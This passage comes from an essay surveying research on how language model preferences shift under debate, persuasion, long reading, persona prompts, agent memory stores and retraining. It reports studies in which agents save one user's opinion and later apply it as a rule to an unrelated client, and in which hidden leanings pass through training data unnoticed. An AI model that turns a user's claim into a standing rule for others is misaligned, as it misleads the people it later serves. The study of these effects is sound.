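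Without pressure, all three models leaned towards self-direction and universalism. When a user argued for the other value, the assistant shifted towards it. This reversed the lean towards universalism, but not the stronger lean towards self-direction. When the researchers also instructed the assistant to oppose the user, the side that matched the model's original lean usually prevailed.

Instructions often lost their effect over time. In one condition, the assistant's written instructions and the user both favoured the value the model liked less. In five of the six combinations of model and value conflict, the assistant still moved back towards its original lean between the first turn and the last. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, moved 0.89 towards self-direction even though the instructions and the user favoured security. It moved 0.50 the same way without any pressure, so only part of the movement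 was a reaction to pressure.

A leaning that persists despite opposition is better evidence of a lasting preference than a single answer. But the probe's scores correlated at only about 0.65 with the labels on its training texts, and Liscio and colleagues did not ask the models to choose between options. A model can generally favour self-direction and still have cyclic preferences among particular jobs or holidays.

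### Ten rounds of debate and 80,000 words of reading

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, compared models' answers before and after a task. They first asked a question x in an empty context, then had the model carry out the task, and asked again with the accumulated text c still in the context. They define a belief shift as a change in the probability of an answer y:

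p(y | x) → p(y | x, c)

Two of the tasks involved argument. In the debate task, two models from different companies took opposing sides for up to ten rounds. In the persuasion task, one model tried to change the other's answer using a set method, such as presenting facts or appealing to empathy. The questions were 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that one model would fulfil and the other would refuse.

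The other two tasks involved no attempt to persuade. Models read up to 80,000 words of conservative or progressive writing in one task, and researched such material on the web in the other. Before and after, they took sides on 51 political questions on topics such as gun control and abortion.

The researchers also tested the models' actions by giving them a task and a set of tools. Using each tool implied a position, much as booking a vegan restaurant implies support for veganism. Another model, GPT-5-mini, judged which position the action supported.

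| Geng and colleagues: share that changed | Debate, stated belief | Debate, action | Reading, stated belief | Reading, action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% | 40.0% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 12.2% | 9.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 6.7% | 15.6% |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0% | 25.6% |

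Persuasion by facts had an even larger effect on GPT-5, changing 72.7% of its stated beliefs. When the researchers replaced the two options with a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-5 moved an average of 29 points away from its initial side after a debate.

Some of these changes may be due to chance. If a model picks one side 70% of the time in fresh sessions, asking it twice will produce different answers 42% of the time, even with no argument in between. Chance is a poor explanation for the changes on the political questions, because GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its answers after web research. The debates have no such comparison, and the researchers chose some of the debate questions because models disagree about them.

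Models moved towards the politics of the text they had read. Conservative writing had the larger effect, probably because most of the models' initial answers were progressive and left more room to move towards conservative ones.

To find out which parts of the reading mattered, Geng and colleagues then hid the sentences closest in meaning to the survey questions. In a smaller test on selected texts and ten topics, Grok 4 still changed 90% of its answers after reading conservative material with 200 such sentences hidden. Hiding sentences had no consistent effect in other cases either. The researchers conclude that the overall framing of a long text matters more than specific information about the question. If so, the models were closer to continuing in the manner of what they had read than to weighing reasons. The test is rough, since a sentence can be relevant to a question without resembling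 it.

In the persuasion task, stated beliefs changed mostly in the early rounds, while actions kept changing as the conversation got longer. An experimenter who tracked only the stated beliefs might wrongly conclude that the model had stopped changing.

Stated beliefs and actions often change at similar rates, but the rates could also be similar if a model changed its stated views on one set of questions and its actions on another. After debates, though, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its actions much more often than its stated beliefs, and GPT-5 did the reverse. Geng and colleagues describe beliefs and actions as partly misaligned.

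### From beliefs to preferences

Geng and colleagues define a stated belief as "the stated preference on a statement or proposition", so their measure comes close to a forced choice. It is closest for the moral dilemmas, where the model chooses which of two courses is right. An answer to a political question also depends on what one believes about the facts. Two people who both want fewer deaths may disagree about gun control because they expect it to have different effects. If one of them reads convincing research and changes sides, her ranking of the outcomes does not change. The 27.2% for Grok 4 may therefore overstate how much its preferences changed. A stricter test would describe the outcomes in full and ask the model to choose between them before and after the reading.

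A model's preferences can also shift without becoming less coherent. Suppose a model prefers A to B, B to C and A to C. If a debate reverses only the last preference, the three form a cycle. If it reverses all three, the model ranks the options C, B, A, which is as coherent as the original order. Geng and colleagues did not test triples of options, so their results cannot distinguish these cases.

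Their results are more informative about agreement between sessions. If each of GPT-5's answers independently had a 54.7% chance of changing in a debate, the answers after two separate debates would match about half the time, as often as two coin tosses. Actual agreement could be much higher if debates tend to change the same answers each time.

### Divergence that stops growing

If every exchange could shift a model's answers, we might expect them to move further and further from where they began. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that they do not. At each turn, they compared a test model with a reference model that had read the same conversation, using a measure called Kullback–Leibler divergence:

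D(t) = Σ q(y) × log( q(y) / p(y) )

The sum runs over every possible next token y. The test model gives that token the probability q(y), and the reference model gives it p(y). D(t) is zero when the two models have identical probabilities. If the test model gives two tokens probabilities of 80% and 20%, and the reference model gives each 50%, D(t) is about 0.19.

The experiments measured how far Qwen2 7B and two sizes of Llama 3.1 diverged from GPT-4.1, which had the user's original goal in its prompt. In one task, a model rewrote a passage eight times as three academic bullet points while the user asked for an increasingly chatty style. In the other, it played a shop or airline customer with a particular goal. Divergence went up and down but did not grow steadily in either task. Reminding the models of the goal lowered average divergence in the customer task by 6% to 12%.

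Dongre and colleagues explain the pattern with a recurrence, which gives each turn's divergence in terms of the last:

D(t+1) = D(t) + g(D(t)) + η(t) − δ(t)

Here g is a systematic tendency to rise or fall, η is random noise, and δ is the effect of a reminder. To estimate the tendency, they fitted a straight line to the changes:

D(t+1) − D(t) = a + b × D(t)

If b is negative, high divergence (D) tends to be followed by a fall. The equilibrium is the value of D at which the expected change is zero, −a/b. For Llama 3.1 70B without reminders, a was 15.5 and b was −1.05, so the equilibrium was 14.8.

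They interpret the negative values of b as a force that restores the model to its equilibrium, but random noise would also produce negative values. If each turn's divergence were a random draw unrelated to the one before, an unusually high value would normally be followed by a lower one, b would be −1 on average, and the line would explain half of the variation in the changes. Without reminders, b was −1.05 for Llama 3.1 70B and −0.96 for GPT-4.1, and the line explained 49% of the variation in both cases. Divergence in these conversations therefore seems to vary randomly around a constant level. This is still evidence against runaway drift over eight or ten turns, but it gives no reason to think that something pulls a model back once it has moved.

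Two of the other estimates fit the theory badly. Reminders should lower the equilibrium, but for Llama 3.1 70B it rose from 14.8 to 15.7. For Llama 3.1 8B with reminders, b was −2.44. In the fitted equation, each departure from the equilibrium would then lead to an opposite departure 1.44 times as large, so the model would never settle. Each conversation had so few turns that these estimates are probably too imprecise to support either conclusion.

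Divergence can also stay constant while a preference reverses. If a model names A 80% of the time in one turn and 20% of the time in the next, its D(t) from an evenly split reference is 0.19 in both turns. In any case, the experiments measured how well the models kept to a user's goal, which a model could do perfectly without having stable preferences of its own.

### Conversations between models

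An attractor is a state that a dynamical system approaches from many starting points, as a pendulum comes to rest at the bottom of its swing. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) looked for attractors in 20-turn debates between two models on 20 controversial topics. They converted each message into a list of 384 numbers representing its content, then subtracted the topic's average to leave only differences in approach.

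When two copies of the same model debated, their final messages fell within a region typical of that model. The distance from each model's region to the nearest other region was greater than the spread of the model's own messages. The researchers found similar regions when they repeated some debates and when they assigned no sides. The regions mostly reflect how each model talks. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 often commented on the conversation itself, while Grok 4.1 disagreed most and made the most rebuttals.

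Ko and Geiping also describe a more extreme case that Anthropic reported in 2025. Over 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols, a state Anthropic called "spiritual bliss".

Opinions settled as well. After every turn, each model filled in a questionnaire about the topic, scored from 1 to 5. When models were not assigned sides, their scores stabilised at different levels and did not become steadily more extreme. Grok 4.1 was more supportive of the statements, while Claude Haiku settled below the midpoint. The scores are averages over statements on 20 different controversies, so these differences don't necessarily mean that each model found its own view. A model that tended to agree with any statement would also settle at a high level.

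The endpoint changed when a model talked to a different model instead of a copy of itself. Ko and Geiping measured this shift on a scale from 0, the region the model reached with its copy, to 1, its partner's region. On average, Claude Haiku moved 0.27 of the way and GPT-4.1 nano moved 0.67. Stances also depended on the partner. Some models became more neutral whichever side they had to defend, and GPT models told to oppose a statement sometimes ended up more supportive of it.

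### Characters and values that fade

Developers and users often tell a model to play a character. If the model gradually returns to its usual behaviour, conversations that start with different characters should become more alike. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, tested this with seven models, eight fictional characters and conversations of more than 100 rounds. They cut each conversation off at ten points, including the beginning and the end, and asked the same test questions each time.

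The models became less faithful to their characters as the conversations grew longer, especially when the user was asking for practical help. Their answers to a personality questionnaire moved from the character's traits towards those of the same model without a character. Every conversation fit within the models' context windows, so the original instruction was always present, but it had less effect as the conversation went on.

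It is more likely that the models stopped following the instruction to play a character than that they discovered new preferences. The result is close to the test for discovery, in which sessions with different starting points should arrive at the same place, but the models' usual personality existed before the conversation and appears in the first round of any session without a character. If their usual preferences contain cycles, returning to them would bring the cycles back too.

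Luz de Araujo and colleagues measured personality, knowledge and style, so their results may not apply to values. *Stick to your Role!* (2024) measured values, using an older model, Mixtral 8x7B, in simulated conversations of different lengths. It measured stability as the correlation between a model's rankings of values in different contexts, which is similar to agreement between sessions. Stability fell as the conversations got longer, although Mixtral had been the most stable model in shorter ones. The characters Mixtral played also drifted towards a similar set of values.

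Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, found much less movement. They based 1,200 characters on people who had answered the World Values Survey, an international study of social attitudes. The characters discussed topics such as the retirement age in about 4,000 conversations, and each character carried a summary of its past discussions into the next one. Only 2% to 7% of characters drifted substantially from their values.

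More than half of the characters, however, had failed to express their assigned values from the start. The low rate may partly reflect this early failure, because a character that already talks like the underlying model is unlikely to drift. The researchers also classified each character on two dimensions with only three levels each, which could hide smaller changes.

Values in free text are hard to measure. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) had several models rate how strongly texts supported or opposed a value. The models disagreed about whether the text supported or opposed the value for 48% of texts. Having them rank texts against each other reduced this to 29%. Apparent drift in a conversation may therefore depend on which model judges it, and pairwise choices would probably give a clearer result.

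### Steady endpoints without a discovered preference

A model's stated preferences can stop drifting and still be incoherent. If the model mixes several preference orderings, as in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, and the proportions stay fixed, its majority choices could form the same cycle at every turn of a long conversation.

If a conversation makes one of those orders more likely than the others, the model's choices will become more coherent. Whether this counts as discovery depends on what selected the order. Suppose half of all users prefer A to B and half prefer B to A, and that after a long conversation the model names its user's favourite 90% of the time. Its preference will look firm in almost every session. Two sessions will agree 82% of the time if their users agree and 18% if they don't, for an average of 50%. The model has not found a preference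 between A and B, because its answer depends on which one the user prefers.

The same reasoning applies to a topic or a text. If a model supports a policy after reading one book and opposes it after reading another, and facts in the books don't explain the difference, then the choice of book determined the preference. Similarly, the price Tufano's students settled on for an unpleasant drink depended on which market they had joined.

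The earlier test for discovery starts sessions with invented answers that fit opposite preference orders. It would also work with simulated users who argue for those orders and then stop. If the sessions converged on one order, researchers would still have to compare it with the order the model gives in fresh sessions, because a match would mean the model had only returned to its default. Evidence of discovery would also require the model's final choices to contain fewer contradictions than its answers at the start.

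## Memory, retraining and the comparison with humans

A person changes a little each time she chooses. She may remember her answer, weigh the options differently or simply decide faster, and she brings all of this to the next round. A language model with fixed weights and no memory store brings nothing to a fresh session. Let s be everything about the chooser that affects the next answer, q the question and a the answer. Then

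person: next s = g(s, q, a)

model in fresh sessions: next s = s

For a person, g may change s only slightly. For the model, s stays the same whatever it answered.

### Choices that people cannot recall

People with anterograde amnesia form few or no new memories that they can consciously recall, so they seem to be the closest human comparison. Lieberman, Ochsner and colleagues (2001), in *Do Amnesics Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance Reduction?*, tested whether choosing still changes what such people like. They compared 12 patients with 12 people of similar age. Everyone ranked 15 art prints, then chose which of two pairs to hang at home. One pair contained the prints they had ranked 4th and 10th, and the other contained their 6th and 12th. After a distracting task, they ranked all 15 again.

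The chosen prints rose in the rankings and the rejected ones fell. The spread was 2.33 places for the patients and 1.98 for the comparison group, which was not a significant difference. It was close to zero for a second set of prints that involved no choice. Yet the patients did not know which prints they had chosen. Of the prints they correctly recognized as part of the choice, they classified only 44% correctly as chosen or rejected, no better than guessing, while the comparison group classified 91% correctly.

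Lieberman and colleagues concluded that people can change their attitudes to fit a choice without remembering the choice. They acknowledged that the change might have happened as the patients chose, while they still had the prints in mind.

Chen and Risen objected to Brehm's experiments because random errors in the rankings can create a spread by themselves. The same objection applies here. The second set of prints cannot correct for these errors, because people's choices had not revealed which of those prints they liked more than their first ranking implied.

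Chammat, El Karoui and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive dissonance resolution depends on episodic memory*, added the missing control. Participants rated holiday destinations twice and chose between pairs they had rated similarly. For half of the destinations, they chose after the first rating, and for the other half, after both. Twelve patients with a milder memory impairment showed a large spread when they chose before the second rating. But for choices they had forgotten, the spread was no larger than when they chose after both ratings. Choosing seemed to change ratings only when people remembered what they had chosen, and healthy participants showed the same pattern.

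This experiment has the better controls, but its result needs some care because the patients correctly recalled only 27% of their choices, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Chammat and colleagues found the same pattern with a stricter measure, which counted a choice as remembered only if the patient also felt they remembered it. People may also be more likely to remember the choices they cared about most, and experimenters can't randomly assign which choices a person remembers. Kumaran and colleagues could do the equivalent with a language model by hiding its first answer.

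If Lieberman and colleagues are right, choosing left a trace in the patients that did not depend on recollection. A model with fixed weights cannot keep such a trace between sessions. On Chammat and colleagues' account, a patient who has forgotten a choice resembles a model in a fresh session, but only in this respect, because people with amnesia can still learn skills. A patient who sees the same lottery for the fifth time may handle it better without recognising it, while a model in a fresh session handles it as if for the first time.

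### What memory features save

Many language models now work as agents, which carry out tasks by calling tools such as a calendar or a payment system. Agents often have a memory store. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems for building personal agents. In Hermes-Agent, a background process rewrites entries in a profile of the user and in a general memory, and a separate tool manages "skills", or saved procedures for later tasks. OpenClaw keeps its memory as text files in the agent's workspace, and saves skills if the user turns that feature on. A new chat starts without the old conversation, but the agent can read the saved files.

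Some systems put all saved text into the instructions at the start of every session. Others search it and add to the context only the entries that most resemble the new request.

Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, write the update after session t as

M(t+1) = U(M(t), H(t); θ)

M is the memory store, H is the conversation in that session, and U is the procedure that writes the notes. θ is the procedure's settings, including which model writes them. The agent's state therefore changes from session to session, as a person's does, even though its weights stay the same.

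A store like this can turn a weak preference into a firm one. Suppose a model picks the safer of two portfolios in 55% of fresh sessions. Many copies each make one choice and save it as a general preference, and afterwards each copy follows its note 95% of the time. Two later sessions of the same copy will agree about 90% of the time. Two sessions of different copies will agree 50.4% of the time, about the same as without notes. A user with one copy would see a settled preference that depends on a single early choice.

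### Repeated behaviour and saved claims

An agent can also store complete records of past tasks. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that retrieve the past tasks most similar to a new one and use them as worked examples. One agent answered questions about hospital records, another planned a car's path, and a third identified attacks on a computer network. The more the new task resembled a retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembled the earlier output. The researchers call this experience following.

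| Xiong and colleagues: success rate | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed memory, nothing added | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every new record added | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Records approved by a language model | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Records checked against the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Saving everything made two of the three agents clearly worse, because they repeated their own mistakes. For the driving agent, the researchers compared each method with a version that stored the correct path instead of the agent's own. When the agent saved every record, its behaviour became more persistent, including its errors, and it fell further behind the error-free version as it completed more tasks.

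The most successful method does not work for preferences, because there is no correct answer to whether a novel is better than a film. A developer could instead save only the choices that do not form a cycle with those already saved. The stored preferences would then always be transitive, but their order would depend on which choices the agent made first.

Saved preferences may also come from the user. Mao and colleagues ran 1,600 tasks on each of 32 combinations of model and agent system. In one task, a user insisted that throwing belongings away is never right and asked for a keep-everything method called Sentimental Archiving. The agent saved a note that the user preferred this method. In a new chat, someone asked for a decluttering guide for a client without mentioning the method. The agent told the client to catalogue every item under Sentimental Archiving.

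Later answers relied on the user's claim in 68.1% of runs where the agent had saved it and 35.6% where it had not. This gap could overstate the effect of saving if agents save the claims they are already most inclined to accept. However, when the researchers firmly instructed one model not to save such claims, its failure rate fell to the level of runs without a saved claim. That would be unlikely if saving had no effect.

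In 38.8% of runs, the claim carried more authority in the saved note than in the user's original statement, so an opinion could become a standing rule. Newer models did better overall. GPT-6 Sol relied on the user's claim in 13% to 15% of runs, depending on the agent system, compared with 53% to 71% for GPT-5.5. But a saved note still more than doubled the newer models' failure rate.

These notes make an agent's later answers agree with what one user said earlier. Mao and colleagues did not test whether the agent's preferences fit a single ranking. Two copies of the agent that serve users with opposite opinions would save opposite notes, so the copies could disagree more with each other as each became more consistent.

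### Traits that affect unrelated tasks

A saved trait can influence a model's choices on unrelated tasks. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, gave eight models notes about a user's private life and then a professional task. In one case, the notes described a user who skims novels, and the task was to merge a large product catalogue. The risk is that the model will choose "quick" instead of "comprehensive" checks before the merge because of the user's reading habits.

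The researchers measured the share of important settings that changed to a worse value. They subtracted the share that changed when the notes described ordinary events without any such trait:

drift = share worsened with trait notes − share worsened with neutral notes

The first share ranged from 0.38 to 0.83 across the models, and the second from 0.05 to 0.12. Dabas and colleagues refined their 105 scenarios to produce as much drift as possible, so these figures do not estimate how often drift happens in ordinary use. Some of the drift came from vocabulary shared between the notes and the settings. When the researchers swapped notes between scenarios to remove this overlap, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 85% of its drift and GPT-5.4 kept 41%.

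Drift also appeared with three widely used memory systems that automatically select what to save. These systems often stored a remark as a general instruction, without its personal context, so the model had no indication that a preference for cheap flights, for example, applied only to flights.

This kind of drift could even raise a coherence score. An agent that chooses the cheapest option in every domain will be easy to predict, and its choices will never form a cycle, except perhaps among ties. But it would be applying one rule to decisions that call for different considerations, as some of Keswani and colleagues' participants may have done when they considered fewer features of each kidney patient. Dabas and colleagues did not test for transitivity, so their results show that a trait spreads, but not whether the agent's choices became more orderly.

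### Restoring a self-description

Some agents also have a file that describes their character. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) tested what happens when someone edits this file, lets the agent collect memories, and then restores the original. The edit replaced GPT-4.1 mini's instructions to be careful and open about uncertainty with instructions to be concise and decisive. While the edited file was in place, simulated users repeatedly asked for quick answers with few caveats, and the agent decided which exchanges to save. Another model then scored the agent's advice on five workplace problems.

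| Tallam: average score from 1 to 7 | Decisive style | Match with current self-description |
|---|---|---|
| Original file, no memories | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited file, no memories | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited file, memories | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Original file restored, memories kept | 5.4 | 3.6 |

Tallam calls the share of the change that remained the identity hysteresis ratio. (Hysteresis is the persistence of an effect after its cause has gone.) Here it is

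(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

so about two-thirds of the shift towards a decisive style survived the return of the original file. Tallam describes the experiment as preliminary. It used one small model and five tasks, and it left the memories in place. Because the weights never changed, deleting the memories as well would have returned the agent to its starting state.

In the saved exchanges, users made requests such as asking the agent to remember that speed mattered more to the team than completeness. The agent may therefore have been following the users' wishes, which would have been reasonable whichever file was active. To separate this from the effect of the edited file, an experimenter would have to collect memories from the same requests with the original file active throughout.

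The last column of the table is the most relevant to coherence. When Tallam restored the file, the match between the agent's advice and its self-description fell from 7.0 to 3.6. The agent's earlier style had persisted, but the agent had become less consistent overall because its instructions now conflicted with its memories.

Memory is also less durable than these experiments might suggest. Zhu and colleagues followed agents with ten memory systems over 50 to 200 sessions, and accuracy generally fell over time. Some agents lost details when they summarised their notes, some retrieved a similar fact instead of the right one, and some kept using a value that the user had since changed. The same errors could affect a record of preferences. For example, an agent might record "novel over film" and "film over concert" in one month and "concert over novel" in another. If it lost a later note reversing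 "film over concert", its remaining notes would form a cycle that it never stated in any single session.

### How training shapes value preferences

Retraining is the only one of these routes through which past interactions change the weights. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, studied its effects under controlled conditions. They took survey questions on which the majorities of two groups disagreed, such as Democrats and Republicans in the United States. They rewrote each question 25 times and trained three open models on sets of answers with different mixtures, from 0% to 100% of one group's opinion. They measured the result as

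agreement = n1 / (n1 + n2)

where n1 and n2 are the numbers of questions on which the model gave the first or the second group's majority answer. A score of 0.5 means that it sided with each group equally often.

The researchers used three training methods. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce example answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of a chosen answer relative to a rejected one. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has the model produce several answers to a question and reinforces those that earn a higher reward than the others. The researchers began with supervised fine-tuning for every model, then trained some further with DPO, GRPO or both.

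On the questions covered in training, the models exaggerated the mix of answers in their training data. If 70% of the answers came from one group, for example, the model would side with that group more than 70% of the time. The exaggeration remained when Liu and colleagues used the models' full probabilities, so it can't be fully explained by always choosing the most probable answer, which would turn a 70% chance of siding with the group on every question into 100% agreement. It was weaker in models whose training ended with GRPO, and it largely disappeared when models reasoned before answering.

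The training also changed answers to survey questions it had not covered, though less strongly. The models had therefore learned more than a list of answers, and some general leaning connected their views on different subjects. This looks more like a coherent set of values than anything the memory studies found. But the mixture of opinions in the corpus determined which way the models leaned, and Liu and colleagues did not check whether the answers fit a preference order.

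Another experiment started from 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced corpus brought all of them close to 0.5. Versions trained further with DPO on a balanced corpus stayed close to their starting values, and some versions trained with GRPO could not reach 0.5 with any mixture.

The earlier test for discovery checks whether versions with different starting points converge. The versions here converged on 0.5, but they did so because the researchers trained them all on the same balanced answers. With a different corpus, they would have converged on a different value. A test for discovery through retraining therefore has to vary the training data as well as the starting point.

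### Equal preferences with unequal stability

Two models can give the same answers and still differ in how easily those answers change. Liu and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1 8B that had started from different positions but all sided with Democrats after two stages of training. They then tried to make the models switch to the Republican answer.

| Liu and colleagues: share of answers that switched | Prompt demanded the other answer | Researchers weakened the last stage of training | More training on the other answers |
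|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral after stage 1 | 39% | 13% | 29% |
| Democratic after stage 1 | 14% | 1% | 26% |
| Republican after stage 1 | 2% | 59% | 37% |

The models that had once sided with Republicans were the hardest to sway with a prompt. They were also the easiest to change by weakening the last stage of training, which suggests that much of their earlier leaning remained in the weights. If a researcher had tested them only with arguments in the context, their preferences would have seemed the firmest of the three.

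Preferences can also spread through training data that has nothing to do with opinions. Liu and colleagues had models with opposite leanings answer 5,000 questions from tests of common sense, general knowledge or arithmetic. They then trained smaller models on the answers, and each smaller model picked up the leaning of the model that had produced its training data, even from the arithmetic problems. A developer could therefore pass on a preference without choosing or noticing it.

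Tallam raises a related concern about agents trained on their own outputs, which could become more consistent with themselves while receiving less correction from outside. The exaggeration that Liu and colleagues measured would make this worse. Suppose a model names A over B 55% of the time, a company trains it on its own answers, and each round of training multiplies the distance from 50% by 1.5, a factor chosen only for illustration. Over five rounds, the share rises to 57.5%, 61%, 67%, 75% and 88%. A copy that started at 45% would fall to 12%, so the two copies would end up with strong but opposite preferences. Liu and colleagues did not run such a loop.

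### Training for consistency

Some methods train models to be consistent without giving them any answers to copy. In *debate*, for example, two models argue over a question, and in *internal coherence maximization* an algorithm searches for a set of answers that support one another. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, argue that such methods are closely related. Each looks, exactly or approximately, for answers that are easy to predict from one another. They define the coherence of a set of answers as

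χ = log₂ P(a1) + log₂ P(a2 | a1) + log₂ P(a3 | a1, a2) + …

where each term uses the probability that the model gives to an answer once it has the previous answers as examples. To raise χ, an algorithm picks one question at a time, draws a new answer to it given all the current answers to the others, and repeats.

Suppose the model is choosing among a novel, a film and a concert, and gives each of its first two answers a probability of 0.5. When those answers imply a third, it gives the implied answer a probability of 0.9. The order novel, film, concert then has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9, so its χ is −2.15. The cycle that begins with the same two answers has a χ of −5.32. Training for a higher χ would remove the cycle. But the reverse order (concert, film, novel) also has a χ of −2.15, so this training would make the model's preferences transitive without determining their order.

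Qiu and colleagues prove that, among a family of methods that favour simple sets of answers, the method with the best guarantee of accuracy judges simplicity using a model that closely matches the source of the correct answers. A model trained on a large amount of text is the best available candidate. They also compare the process with reflective equilibrium, the philosopher John Rawls's term for the state someone reaches by adjusting their principles and their judgments about particular cases until the two agree.

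The guarantee does not help with preferences that have no correct answer. Predictable answers can also violate the axioms of expected utility. People often take the certain 3,000 dollars in the first choice and the 20% chance of 4,000 in the second. This pair might be easier for a model trained on human writing to predict than either coherent pair. Raising χ would then strengthen a violation of the independence axiom.

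### Preferences that trainers select

Buchanan and Foster chose the attitudes to risk that they trained into Llama 3.1 8B. Liu and colleagues' models are similar, since their leanings followed the corpus. But if most of the people who rate a model's answers happen to share an opinion, training on their ratings can also produce a firm preference that nobody chose.

To show that a model had settled on a preference by itself, researchers would have to reward consistency without rewarding any particular ranking. They could take versions of the model with different initial leanings, train each one to avoid cyclic preferences, and compare the resulting rankings. If each version kept its initial leaning, the training would only have made existing answers firmer. If all of them reached the same ranking, even with different sets of questions, the ranking would probably have come from something they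 already shared.

This shared source is itself the result of training, because the people who wrote the original text shaped every leaning the model has. No preference of a language model is therefore independent of its training, but researchers can still use the comparison to learn what the later training added. Outside influences shape people's preferences too, and Plott's hypothesis that people discover their preferences is compatible with this.

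### The weights, the session and the agent

Whether "the model" has become more coherent also depends on what "the model" refers to. Suppose a set of weights chooses a novel over a film in 60% of fresh sessions. In one conversation, the model happened to choose the film the first time it was asked and has chosen it ever since. An agent with the same weights has a note reading "prefers novels" and chooses the novel every day. These answers do not conflict if we attribute the first preference to the weights, the second to the model in that conversation, and the third to the agent with its note.

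| Holder of the preference | What stays fixed | Answers to compare | What can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The trained numbers | Those from many fresh sessions | Retraining |
| Session | The weights and the conversation so far | Those within one conversation | The end of the conversation |
| Agent | The weights and the memory store | Those from sessions that read the same notes | Deleted or rewritten notes |

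Repetition can change the last two without changing the weights, so finding more consistent answers in an agent with a memory store provides no new information about the weights. Tallam's finer division has five layers: the original training, the later training that shapes a model's behaviour, the self-description, the memory store, and any changes an agent makes to its own weights. A preference may depend on several of these, as in the agent whose restored self-description conflicted with its memories.

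The agent is in some ways the closest of the three to a person, because its earlier choices can affect its later ones for months. But its parts can be separated, unlike a person's. Someone can copy the notes to a second agent, delete them, or replace the model that reads them. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the model partway through, agents whose model rewrote its own memory lost facts they had kept until then, while agents that searched a store of saved entries were almost unaffected. A recorded preference can therefore remain after the weights that produced it have been replaced.

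The preference recorded in an agent's notes is often the user's. A personal agent that always books the aisle seat may be consistent because its user always prefers the aisle. If she changes her mind and the notes aren't updated, the agent's answers will remain consistent but no longer represent anyone's current preference.

For some practical purposes, the relevant holder is whatever controls the money. Suppose the three sessions from the earlier example, with the orders A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, trade from one account that holds C. A trader can charge the first session a small fee to swap C for B, then the third to swap B for A, and then the second to swap A for C. Each session gets something it prefers, but the account holds C again and has lost three fees.
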